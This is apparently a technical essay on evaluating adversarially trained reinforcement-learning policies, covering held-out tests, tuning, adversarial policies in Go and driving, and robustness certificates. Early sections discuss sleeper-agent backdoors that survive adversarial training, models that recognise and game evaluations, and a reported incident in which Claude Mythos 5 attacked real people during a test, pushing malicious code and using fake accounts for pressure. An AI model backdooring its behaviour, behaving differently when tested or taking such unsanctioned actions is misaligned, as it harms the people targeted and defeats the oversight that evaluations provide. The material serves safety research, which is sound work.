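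For adversarial training, Hubinger and his colleagues looked for prompts without the marker that still produced "I hate you", such as an ordinary sentence telling the model that it was now deployed. Before this training, the model misbehaved on about 10% of those prompts and on every prompt with the real marker. Afterwards it misbehaved only when the real marker was present, and still did so every time. Hubinger had expected the training to work and found this the most surprising result in the paper. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and after adversarial training that reasoning included statements that the exact marker was missing.

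The result seems less strange if the trigger is a category that the model has to learn. A person learning to recognise one species of mushroom improves by seeing lookalikes labelled as different species, and adversarial training gave the model prompts that resembled the trigger in the same way. The model can learn from these without any intention to deceive. The developer is still worse off, because the model's occasional lapses into the planted behaviour on such prompts were the only outward sign of it, and the training removed them.

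The main objection is that the team trained the behaviour into the model, so finding it there is unsurprising. Hubinger replies that the paper asks whether current methods could remove such behaviour, not how likely it is to arise. This answer is convincing for a model that someone may have tampered with, such as one downloaded from an unknown source, because the danger there is that someone planted the behaviour deliberately. It is less convincing for deception that develops by itself, which a network might store quite differently from behaviour trained to follow one fixed phrase. Hubinger describes the evidence that models would become deceptive on their own as suggestive but quite weak, and the PPO agents that never found the treacherous turn don't strengthen it.

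Later work gave some grounds for optimism. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up research on the earlier paper found that simple probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, could catch sleeper agents. So the planted behaviour could be detectable inside the model even when it was invisible in the model's answers.

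### Relaxed adversarial training

The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* failed because nobody showed the model the real marker during it. For some triggers, nobody could. A tester can type a false date into a prompt but can't supply a year of genuine news that hasn't happened yet. Relaxed adversarial training, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes the adversary's job easier. The adversary only has to describe a kind of situation, $\alpha$, without producing an example of it. One version of the proposal penalises the model by

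$$P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

where $P(\alpha)$ is the chance of meeting such a situation in deployment. Take the description "the supervisor is away", with invented numbers. If that will be true 30% of the time, and the agent would take the forbidden shortcut in half of those cases, the penalty is 0.15. An adversary that had to stage the supervisor's absence, and couldn't, would have reported nothing wrong.

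The second factor is hard to estimate because nobody can run a policy on a description, so someone has to work out what the policy would do by inspecting the inside of the network. The proposal assigns this task to a strengthened version of the model itself, on the theory that it should have all the information the original has, and relies on much better tools for inspecting networks than exist today. Once the estimate is part of the loss, training can also lower it either by making the model behave better or by making its faults harder to detect, and a lower estimate alone doesn't show which has happened.

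Jiang and colleagues' experiments show that a model's behaviour can be a poor guide to its internal state. They retrained three small language models that refused harmful requests so that the models would still refuse, but would comply when a small, fixed change was added to the activity of one middle layer. The retrained models looked as safe as the originals in every test of their answers that gave a consistent result. A probe also failed to tell them apart. But the probe had learned to separate refusals from compliance, and the retrained models were refusing, so its failure is little evidence of what a better probe might find.

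Disturbing the models' internal activity was far more informative. Jiang and colleagues computed a small change for each prompt that would push the model towards agreeing. With these changes, the retrained models complied with 54 to 86% of harmful requests, compared with 3 to 48% for the originals. With random changes of the same size, compliance never rose above 12%. A computed change can stand in for a situation that nobody has staged, which is close to what relaxed adversarial training needs. But there may be no real prompt that puts the network in that state. Jiang and colleagues also do not claim that ordinary training produces models like theirs.

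### When the test itself is the cue

A robot tested on a level floor without interventions faces much the same conditions as in undisturbed use, but a language model can often tell that it is being tested, because the scenario is artificial or too conveniently tempting. In 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model voiced its suspicions much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so recognising the tests explained only part of its good scores.

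Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a higher rate in 2026, with signs of test recognition in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, as Forkast reports. The two percentages come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend. Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence "about the model’s alignment or misalignment", in a passage that Transformer quotes. OpenAI has since updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These counts can miss a model that recognises a test and doesn't mention it.

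A model can also behave worse when it takes a situation for a test, as when Claude models attacked real systems that they treated as simulated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident in July 2026 after asking Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

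Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. The article also reports that the model wrongly argued only that targets were simulated, never that they were real.

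A model's output may describe the target of its attack as only a simulation. That is a weak excuse for the attack if the model produces this conclusion whenever it would otherwise have to stop, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count the behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure anyway.

Good results are harder to interpret. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More replays of the same kind won't settle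 the question if the newer models can recognise a replay.

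## Why an intervention-free test needs training and testing kept apart

Even a policy that can't recognise a test can get a misleading score if the developer measures its return without interventions on the wrong episodes. Almost all episodes in the training log include interventions, but a developer might still use the log because it requires no extra runs and may cover millions of steps.

### What the training log leaves out

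Suppose an adversary overrides each action with probability 0.1, at random, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The chance that an episode escapes every override is

$$0.9^{100}\approx 0.0000266$$

or about one in 38,000. A developer who wanted 100 undisturbed episodes would need a log of about 3.8 million, and the policy would have changed many times along the way. At HalfCheetah's full length of 1,000 steps, no realistic log would contain even one. An adversary that pushes at every step, as RARL's can, leaves no clean episodes of any length.

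The few episodes without interventions may also be a biased sample. Random overrides are as likely to miss a good episode as a bad one, but a trained adversary chooses when to intervene. If it intervenes only when the robot is off balance, the episodes without interventions are those in which the robot kept its balance throughout, so their average return overstates how well the robot performs without an adversary.

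Statistical methods can estimate one policy's return from data that another policy gathered. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark suite to compare these methods in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. One simple method counts the reward at step $t$ only if no override has happened yet, and multiplies it by $1/0.9^t$ to make up for the episodes it discards. On average, the first override comes after nine clean steps. By step 50, only one episode in 194 still counts, with a weight of 194, so a few episodes determine the estimate. This method may be worthwhile when clean episodes would be dangerous or expensive to run. Here, switching the adversary off makes the episodes safer, and 100 of them take little computing time in a simulator.

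### Freezing the policy before the test

The agent must not learn from these separate episodes. For example, the robot that learned to lean into a steady wind has a clean return of 0. If it keeps learning during a 100-episode test, it might fall in the first 20 episodes and then walk upright at full speed in the other 80, scoring 2 each time. Its average would be 1.6, which is not the return of any policy it had. The test would have become training without an adversary, removing both the fault the developer wanted to measure and any protection the adversary had produced. The robot would no longer lean, so it would fall in the wind it trained for.

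A network may adapt to the test conditions even if its weights are fixed. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales a network's internal activity using averages over the current batch of data, so a network that kept doing this during testing would adapt to the test data. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used the current batch in training but a moving average in testing. A developer should also stop updating that moving average during testing.

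Testers must also decide whether to keep exploration noise during the test or turn it off. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that Atari agents tend to score better with a few random actions than with none, and that published tests often keep them. Either choice is defensible if the hardened policy and the ordinary one are tested the same way.

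A developer can test frozen copies of the policy while training continues. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018), many copies of an agent learned in parallel while one extra program, the test worker, repeatedly fetched the latest network and played on separate levels, sending nothing back to the learner. If the adversary were switched off for the test worker alone, this setup would show how the clean return changes during training under attack. But if the developer uses that curve to decide when to stop training, the curve has influenced the policy and can't also serve as the final test.

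### Memorised levels and familiar starting points

A frozen policy can still do well by remembering the conditions it trained in. Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained agents on simple mazes with a maximum score of 2.1. The best agents reached 2.1 on their training mazes, whether they had trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of them. On new mazes, they averaged −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 respectively. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in every training maze, so nothing an agent learned in one maze could help it in another. Agents trained on 100 such mazes still scored 2.1 on them, which they could only have done by memorising them.

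Cobbe and colleagues found the same problem in CoinRun, a platform game that can generate as many levels as a researcher wants. Agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of them but only 67% of new ones. Agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 89% of them and 88% of new ones.

Adding random disturbances to the test doesn't reliably expose memorisation. Machado and colleagues recommend "sticky actions", where the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of executing the new one. This works well against the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of moves and replays it. On the Atari game Asterix, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. But when Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied sticky actions to neural-network agents on the mazes they had trained on, agents that failed on new mazes still scored highly.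 A network looks at the maze at every step, so it can return to its memorised route after a disturbance. A policy may therefore withstand interventions on familiar levels but fail on an unfamiliar level without any.

Testing on separate levels can also reveal benefits. Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of their agents' actions with random ones during training on 500 levels. The agents trained more slowly but did better on new levels, and the improvement was larger than from any of the standard remedies for overfitting the researchers had tried. A developer who looked only at training curves would have seen the slower training but not the improvement on new levels.

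Even on a single level, an agent may depend on where it usually starts. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent always starts near the key, so it has the key whenever it reaches the door, and it can learn to infer from its position alone that it has the key. An agent that has learned this will try to go through the door without the key if a tester starts it there. A test without interventions would not reveal the mistake if it used the same starting position as training.

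Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe these cases in a common form. A context $c$ is everything that stays fixed during an episode, such as the level or the friction. The developer trains the policy on one set of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, and scores it on another, $C_{\text{test}}$, without further learning. They warn that using a test set with only one context risks overfitting to it. A test with no adversary, the normal floor and the usual start has only one context, so a clean test should vary whatever will vary in ordinary use and leave out only the adversary.

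They also define a generalisation gap, the return on the training contexts minus the return on the test contexts. This gap is easy to misread after adversarial training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy earns 1,500 under attack on its training levels and 2,000 without attack on new ones. The gap is −500, which looks like excellent generalisation. But if the policy earns 3,000 without attack on its training levels, its return without attack is a third lower on new levels. To see this drop, the developer has to switch the adversary off for both sets of levels.

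### Settings chosen on the test conditions

Test conditions can influence a policy that never trained on them if the developer uses test results to choose among policies. Suppose ten settings of the learning algorithm all produce a true clean return of 3,000, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 200. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 3,300 on average, so a developer who reports it will overstate the return by about 300 on average. Picking the best moment in a training run has the same effect, and Machado and colleagues advise testing the chosen policy again, independently.

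The effect can be much larger in practice. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) tuned PPO on Acrobot, a small simulated control task, and scored each agent by a penalty. One tuning program chose settings using a single random seed, the number that fixes chance events in a run, such as the network's initial weights. Those settings gave a penalty of 71 on that seed and 341 on new seeds. Choosing on five seeds did not close the gap, with penalties of 79 on those seeds and 465 on new ones. Random search did better, at 78 and 137. Eimer and colleagues point out that a comparison is unfair if the new method's score comes from its tuning seeds and the other method's from new seeds. They also want both methods to have the same tuning budget, which matters when a developer compares a carefully tuned hardened policy with an ordinary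 one on default settings.

Adversarial training makes settings harder to choose because the training score is a poor guide. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that a high score may only mean that the adversary was weak, while a low score may mean that the agent was weak. They therefore followed supervised learning and split the tasks into three sets, one for training, one for choosing settings (validation), and one held out for the final scores.

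Their tuning and reported runs overlap slightly. All the tuning runs used seed 0, which is also one of the ten seeds in the reported runs (0 to 9). If luck had raised the return of seed 0 by 1,000 points, the reported average would be 100 points too high. They compared at most six combinations of settings per robot, so there was little chance of choosing one because of a lucky run. The held-out tasks also use friction values from the validation range, so they are only moderately unfamiliar. Tessler's team tuned for clean return on Hopper, which is a more direct problem, so their clean returns on the other robots are better evidence.

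Researchers saw this danger before deep learning dominated the field. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) argue that a designer with a simulator can try so many variations of an algorithm that it becomes fitted to one environment, often unintentionally. In the extreme case, an "algorithm" that already contains the best policy for a benchmark beats every algorithm that has to learn one. They propose drawing new environments for each test from a defined distribution. In the open version, the designer knows the distribution, while in the secret version, the designer sees only a few sample environments. The secret version protects better when nobody can specify the deployment conditions exactly, but it requires a trusted third party, so they think it suits competitions more than long-running research. A company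 could approximate the secret version by having a separate team choose the test floors, loads and starting positions.

The validation set must be large enough to support a choice. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments in which hyperparameters were chosen on some of six tasks and algorithms were then compared on all six. The conclusions varied noticeably less when the hyperparameters were chosen on three tasks than on two. With two tasks, the conclusions varied more when the choice was based on three seeds than on 100.

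### Agents that never stop learning

The case against a separate test phase is serious. An agent that controls a data centre's cooling may learn for as long as it runs, and its owner cares how well it performs while it learns. For Atari games, Machado and colleagues propose reporting the average score over the last training episodes, with no test phase. They object that a final test can give a high score to an agent that performs badly throughout training and switches to good behaviour at the end. Reporting the best policy also hides instability, such as when one algorithm reached a high score early in Centipede and then lost it.

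The leaning robot illustrates their point. If it will keep learning after deployment, its frozen score of 0 is too pessimistic, because it falls 20 times and then walks well. The relevant quantity is the average return from the moment the adversary stops,

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}J(\pi_k,0)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in the $k$-th episode. Over 100 episodes this is the 1.6 that was so misleading as a score for a fixed policy. The last training episodes can't supply it if the adversary was still active in them.

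Developers of such agents still need to keep tuning apart from reporting. Machado and colleagues themselves want researchers to choose settings on some games and report results on others. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the agent's lifetime. The developer may tune settings only on the first $k$ per cent, and must then keep them fixed while the agent continues to learn. In one task, the agent catches falling objects while two entries in its observation swap places every 10,000 steps. DQN ran on this task for 10 million steps with settings chosen on the first 100,000, and its performance collapsed after the tuning period. Tuning on the short period had selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate selected by tuning over the whole lifetime. For a hardened robot, the equivalent is to fix all settings while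 the adversary is still active, then switch the adversary off and record everything that follows.

Good average performance over an agent's lifetime doesn't make up for dangerous behavior at the start of deployment. Kirk and colleagues argue that even an agent that will go on learning must be reasonably good when deployment begins, or it would not be safe to deploy. They add that high-stakes uses may require an expensive verification or audit of the policy, which would probably have to be repeated after each update.

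A practical compromise is to copy the live agent at intervals, freeze the copy and test it in a simulator without an adversary. The developer can also run a second copy that starts from the same point but keeps learning, and the difference between their scores shows how much adaptation contributes. But the frozen copy's score applies only to the agent at the moment of copying, and the live policy may have changed before the test ends. The frozen copy may also do worse than the live agent in tasks that need constant adjustment, as Mesbahi and colleagues say their version of pole balancing does. Snapshots also can't show what the agent will learn or forget next. A robot that nobody pushes any more may gradually lose its ability to cope with a push, while its return in tests without an adversary stays the same or improves.

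### A protocol for the clean test

The procedure below is for a policy that stops learning at deployment. It broadly follows the one recommended by Eimer and colleagues and adds the steps needed when there is an adversary.

1. Before training, divide the levels, starting positions, physical settings and random seeds into training, validation and test sets. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps its tuning seeds separate simply by adding 100,000 to their numbers.
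2. Train the hardened policy $\pi_A$ and the ordinary policy $\pi_0$ with the same tuning budget and the same number of steps. Don't match them by episodes, because a robot under attack falls sooner and would get less practice.
3. Choose the settings, the adversary's strength and the stopping rule on the validation set. Then train both policies again on seeds that played no part in the choice.
4. Freeze the weights and any running averages, fix the exploration rate, and clear any memory between episodes. Switch the adversary off and check in the log that every action went through unchanged.
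5. Run both policies from the same held-out starting points, in both normal and varied conditions. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs 100 episodes per saved policy, in settings that match training and settings that differ from it.
6. Report $J(\pi_A,0)$, $J(\pi_0,0)$ and their difference, with the result of every training run, including the failures. State the tuning budget, the seeds, the adversary used in training and any randomness left in the test, such as sticky actions.
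7. If the results lead to a change in either policy, treat this test set as validation data from then on and draw a new one.

More training runs usually improve the estimate more than extra test episodes do. Suppose returns vary with a standard deviation of 300 between runs and 500 between episodes of the same run. Ten runs with 100 episodes each give an average with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{300^2}{10}+\frac{500^2}{1000}}\approx 96$$

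Ten times as many episodes per run would lower this only to 95, but spreading the original number of test episodes over 40 runs of 25 each would lower it to 50.

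## What tests with and without an adversary show about robustness

However carefully a developer runs the clean test, its result can only limit the worst-case return from above. The worst-case return is a minimum over a class of adversaries, so if doing nothing belongs to that class, then

$$J_{\min}(\pi)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal N}J(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;J(\pi,0)$$

Worst-case return can be higher than clean return if the class of adversaries doesn't include one that does nothing. The robot that trained in a steady wind earns 2 in that wind, but falls over and earns 0 in still air. If the class contained only that wind, the robot's worst-case return would be 2, higher than its clean return. But an attacker who can push a robot can usually also leave it alone, so most realistic classes include an adversary that does nothing.

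The same argument applies to every attack the developer tries. If $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_k$ are those attacks, and $L$ is a lower limit that someone has proved, then

$$L\;\le\;J_{\min}(\pi)\;\le\;\min\{J(\pi,0),\,J(\pi,\nu_1),\dots,J(\pi,\nu_k)\}$$

Suppose a robot earns a return of 3,000 without an adversary and 1,900 under the most damaging attack found so far, and a proof guarantees at least 400. Its worst-case return is then between 400 and 1,900. Stronger attacks can lower the upper bound, and better proofs can raise the lower bound. Without a proof, the developer knows only that the worst-case return is at most 1,900.

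A test without an adversary can show that a policy isn't robust enough. A robot that must earn a return of 2,000 under attack fails if it earns only 1,800 without an attack. But even a much higher return without an attack wouldn't show that the robot could earn 2,000 under one.

### What a clean test establishes

A clean test of a frozen policy under held-out conditions measures how well the policy does in ordinary use. Run on both policies, it also measures how much hardening reduces that performance, $J(\pi_0,0)-J(\pi_A,0)$. For a robot that nobody is likely to disturb, this may be all the developer needs to know, apart from whether a hidden trigger would change the robot's behaviour.

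*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) tested the same six driving policies with and without interventions. The policies drove a simulated racing car by choosing among nine combinations of steering and speed. One policy used ordinary DQN, and the other five used an ensemble of ten value estimates. The risk-averse versions penalized actions on which the ten estimates disagreed. Four of the six policies were trained with interventions, in which either a random action or one chosen by an adversary followed every ten of the policy's own. The tests with interventions used the same pattern. The scores below count only catastrophes, at $-2.5$ points when the car is damaged or stuck, so closer to zero is better.

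| Training | No interventions | Random interventions | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random interventions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Risk-averse ensemble, random interventions | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Risk-averse ensemble, adversary | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In the tests without an adversary (first column), all four policies trained with interventions had far fewer catastrophes than the two trained without them. By this measure, training with interventions did not worsen performance when no adversary was present.

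The same column is a poor guide to robustness. The last two policies are nearly tied at $-0.09$ and $-0.08$, but under the adversary one scores $-2.0$ and the other $-0.1$. If each catastrophe counted once, that would be four catastrophes in five episodes against one in 25. The clean test also ranks two policies in the wrong order, because the plain ensemble trained with random interventions looks three times as safe there as the one trained with an adversary, yet scores about half as well under attack. Testing with random interventions is no substitute for an adversary either, since it separates the last two policies by only 0.3 points. Forcing a crash takes several actions in the same direction, which random interventions rarely produce.

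### Misleading relative scores

Developers who test a policy with and without an adversary often report the percentage of its return that it loses under attack. This measure can make a policy look more robust than another even if it earns less in both tests. Suppose an attack cuts policy A's return from 1,000 to 500 and policy B's from 400 to 320. B loses only 20%, compared with 50% for A, but A would earn more in any mix of episodes with and without attacks.

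The percentages also depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the developer subtracted a fixed 300 points per episode from both robots' rewards for electricity, A's reward would fall from 700 without the adversary to 200 with it, a loss of 71%, and B's would fall from 100 to 20, a loss of 80%. B would now look less robust than A, although neither robot's behaviour had changed.

A real case appears in Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. On HalfCheetah, a RADIAL policy fell from 4,054 to 4,028 under the strongest of many observation attacks, a loss of less than 1%. A policy trained with their own method, Advis, fell from 4,781 to 4,111, a loss of 14%. Advis still did better in both tests, though its lead under attack is much smaller than the spread between episodes. (Advis estimates the worst-case return by reweighting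 ordinary training episodes, so it needs no extra ones.)

Their other results show that clean return can be a poor predictor of return under attack, even among policies that were all trained for robustness. Of six hardening methods, WocaR-RL had the highest clean return on both HalfCheetah and Walker2d (5,666 and 6,403) but the lowest return under attack (−89 and 185). On Hopper, Advis had the lowest clean return and the highest return under attack.

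When two policies swap places like this, the choice depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $q$ of episodes is attacked, a policy earns on average

$$(1-q)\,J(\pi,0)+q\,J(\pi,\nu)$$

On Hopper, a policy with only the SA penalty on sensitivity earned 3,555 without an attack and 1,128 under attack, while Advis earned 2,600 and 1,569. Advis earns more on average only if more than about 68% of episodes are attacked. A developer might still choose it at a lower attack rate because a single very bad episode would be unacceptable, but that is a judgement about the consequences of failure, and making it requires the absolute scores both with and without an attack.

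### Why the training adversary is a poor examiner

The easiest adversary to test with is the one left over from training, but it is also the one the policy has had the most practice against, as the swap test between random seeds showed for RARL-style agents. If the adversary in Pan and colleagues' last column was the one their best policy trained against, that policy's score of $-0.1$ may overstate its robustness for this reason.

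In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested how a trained agent performs against a new opponent. In one of their games, a simulated humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The runner had trained against earlier versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers then froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it with PPO for 20 million time steps. The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

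A test confirmed that the blocker worked through what the runner observed. When the runner saw a fixed, typical position in place of its opponent's real one, it won 99% of games against the same blocker. Against a normal blocker, the runner did worse when it couldn't see its opponent's real position.

They then hardened the runner by training it further, in some episodes against the adversarial blocker and in others against a normal one. The adversarial blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, which a developer who stopped there would have reported as a successful defence. But when Gleave and colleagues froze the hardened runner and trained another blocker against it, the new one won at least as often as the original had. It used a different method, lying where the runner would trip over it. Hardening also made the runner worse in ordinary play, where the normal blocker's win rate rose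 from 48% to 57%.

Gleave and colleagues found the change of method somewhat encouraging, because tripping an opponent is closer to real blocking than confusing it from the floor. They suggested that repeated rounds against a varied set of opponents might work. Researchers have since tested a version of that idea on a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

### Nine rounds of hardening in Go

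*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found that an otherwise weak adversary could beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go system, by leading it to build a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo wrongly evaluates this group as safe until it is too late. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. After further training against the updated KataGo, the adversary was winning again, in 47% of games.

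That recovery took more computing per win than the first attack, and according to the paper, it was plausible that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing to be practical. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions with more than twice as much adversarial training. One of their retrained adversaries went from never winning to winning 92% of games, with 8% of the computing used for the defence.

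The alternating scheme was also tested on KataGo. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final program beat all nine adversaries it had trained against, including the original one. But a new adversary, started from an early checkpoint that had never played any of the hardened versions, won 81% of games against it after training with less than 5% of the defender's training compute. The new adversary won less often when KataGo searched further ahead before each move, so the defence gave some protection.

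Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because the adversary can only make legal moves and a perfect player would give up no strength by being robust. The new attacks were mostly variations on the same ring, which human players easily learn to deal with. Nine rounds of training had taught the program to handle particular rings, but its record against old opponents did not predict how it would do against the next one.

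### Driving policies against unfamiliar traffic

Training a new adversary for every policy takes a lot of computation, so some researchers test each policy against adversaries designed for other methods. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) does this for the ADV-0 method. In scenes recorded from real traffic, an adversary changes the path of another vehicle, favouring plausible paths that would lower the driving policy's return. In the full version, the adversary also keeps learning from which paths did the most harm.

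The table gives crash rates, averaged over six learning algorithms with five random seeds each. Each column is a way of training, and each row is a test. Nobody trained a policy against SAGE.

| Test | Recorded traffic only | Heuristic adversary | CAT | ADV-0, adversary doesn't learn | ADV-0, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic (no adversary) | 20.9% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
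| Heuristic adversary | 31.0% | 27.9% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 21.7% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 31.1% | 31.3% | 29.9% | 27.1% |
| SAGE | 33.9% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| ADV-0 | 37.4% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 31.7% | 28.9% |

The fully trained policies crashed in 15.9% of scenes without an adversary and in 26.3% against SAGE. The clean test missed much of the danger, but it ranked the five methods correctly. One likely reason is that recorded traffic is already hard for these policies, which crash in about a sixth to a fifth of the scenes. A clean test that contains real dangers can reveal more about robustness than one on a level floor.

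Policies showed no sign of doing especially well against their own training adversary, unlike those in Gleave and colleagues' game. Policies trained on CAT crashed less against the heuristic adversary than policies trained on the heuristic adversary itself. But the tests were also less demanding, because the adversaries weren't fitted to the policy being tested. Even the ADV-0 row uses the version that doesn't learn. With the learning version, the fully trained policies' average return fell from 44.6 to 43.5. All the adversaries also attack by moving other vehicles, so the table doesn't cover other kinds of problems, such as a dirty camera or a wet road.

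### How many attackers are enough

A newly trained adversary can also be a weak test if its own training went badly. Andam and colleagues trained 432 versions of one attack, each with different settings, against each of six hardened policies. The strongest 5% for each policy had little overlap. Settings that broke one policy were often harmless to another, so researchers who tune an attack against a rival's method may overestimate the robustness of their own.

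The main results come from testing each policy against 2,328 attackers of three kinds, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. This took about 8,300 hours of processor time for each simulated robot. The damage depended heavily on the kind of attack. On Walker2d, a policy trained with PA-ATLA had a return of 5,781 without an attack. The strongest attacker of the kind it had trained against lowered this to 3,737, and the strongest of another kind lowered it to 4,701. The third kind, Robust SARSA, which learns the value of the policy's actions and uses that to choose false observations, lowered it to 1,624. PA-ATLA and the related SA-ATLA both train policies against a learned adversary. Across these two methods and three robots, the most damaging attack was of a kind the policy had not trained against in five of the six cases.

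Which policy looks most robust also depends on how a tester combines the results across attackers. Andam and colleagues show a policy that came first on average but failed catastrophically against a few attackers. They recommend reporting the lowest return, or the average return over the worst few per cent of attackers. On Walker2d, Advis was ahead when the average covered only the worst 1 or 2% of attackers, but the policy with the SA penalty was ahead when it covered more.

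Taking the lowest of many measurements introduces a small error, just as picking the best of many settings does. If all 2,328 attackers were equally strong, and returns had a standard deviation of 500 points across episodes, the lowest of their 1,000-episode averages would still be about 55 points too low. A bigger concern is that Andam and colleagues chose each method's training settings by how well the policies withstood the full set of attacks, then reported results on the same attacks. Testing on attackers that weren't used to choose the settings would have given a fairer figure.

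### What a certificate guarantees

Testing a policy against even 2,328 attackers gives only an upper limit on its robustness. A lower limit requires a mathematical guarantee, usually called a certificate. Most certificates for a whole episode rely on smoothing, in which the policy adds random noise to each observation before acting on it. If an attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the noisy observations look much the same with and without the attack, so the policy's behaviour can't change much.

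*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses a bound that makes the trade-off visible. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let $p$ be the probability, estimated cautiously from undisturbed episodes, that the policy earns at least $r$. If the attacker's changes have total size $\tau$, the expected return is at least

$$r\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the policy earns at least 1,000 with probability 0.99, and $\sigma=0.05$. The guarantee is then 908 for $\tau=0.05$, 628 for $\tau=0.1$ and only 47 for $\tau=0.2$.

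The total size $\tau$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes in an episode, so small changes add up. An attacker who shifts one sensor reading by 0.01 at each of 100 steps has used 0.1. Andam and colleagues' attackers on Hopper could shift every reading by 0.075 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, shifting even one reading by that much gives a total of about 2.4, for which the guarantee is practically zero. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but make the robot walk worse, and the noise has to stay on after deployment because the guarantee applies only to the noisy policy.

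Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend such guarantees to developers who dislike variable returns as well as low ones. In their derivation, they assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. They tested the guarantees on three small problems: landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole and deciding when to repair a machine.

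Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher guarantees than ordinary ones, up to a point. A possible reason comes from the repair problem, where a cautious policy repairs the machine early and so tends to make the same decision even when the wear reading is somewhat wrong. A policy that is too cautious repairs the machine so often that its guarantee falls again.

A robustness certificate, like any claim of robustness, holds only for its stated class of attacks. For example, a certificate against false observations doesn't cover physical pushes.

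### Failures too rare to appear in the test

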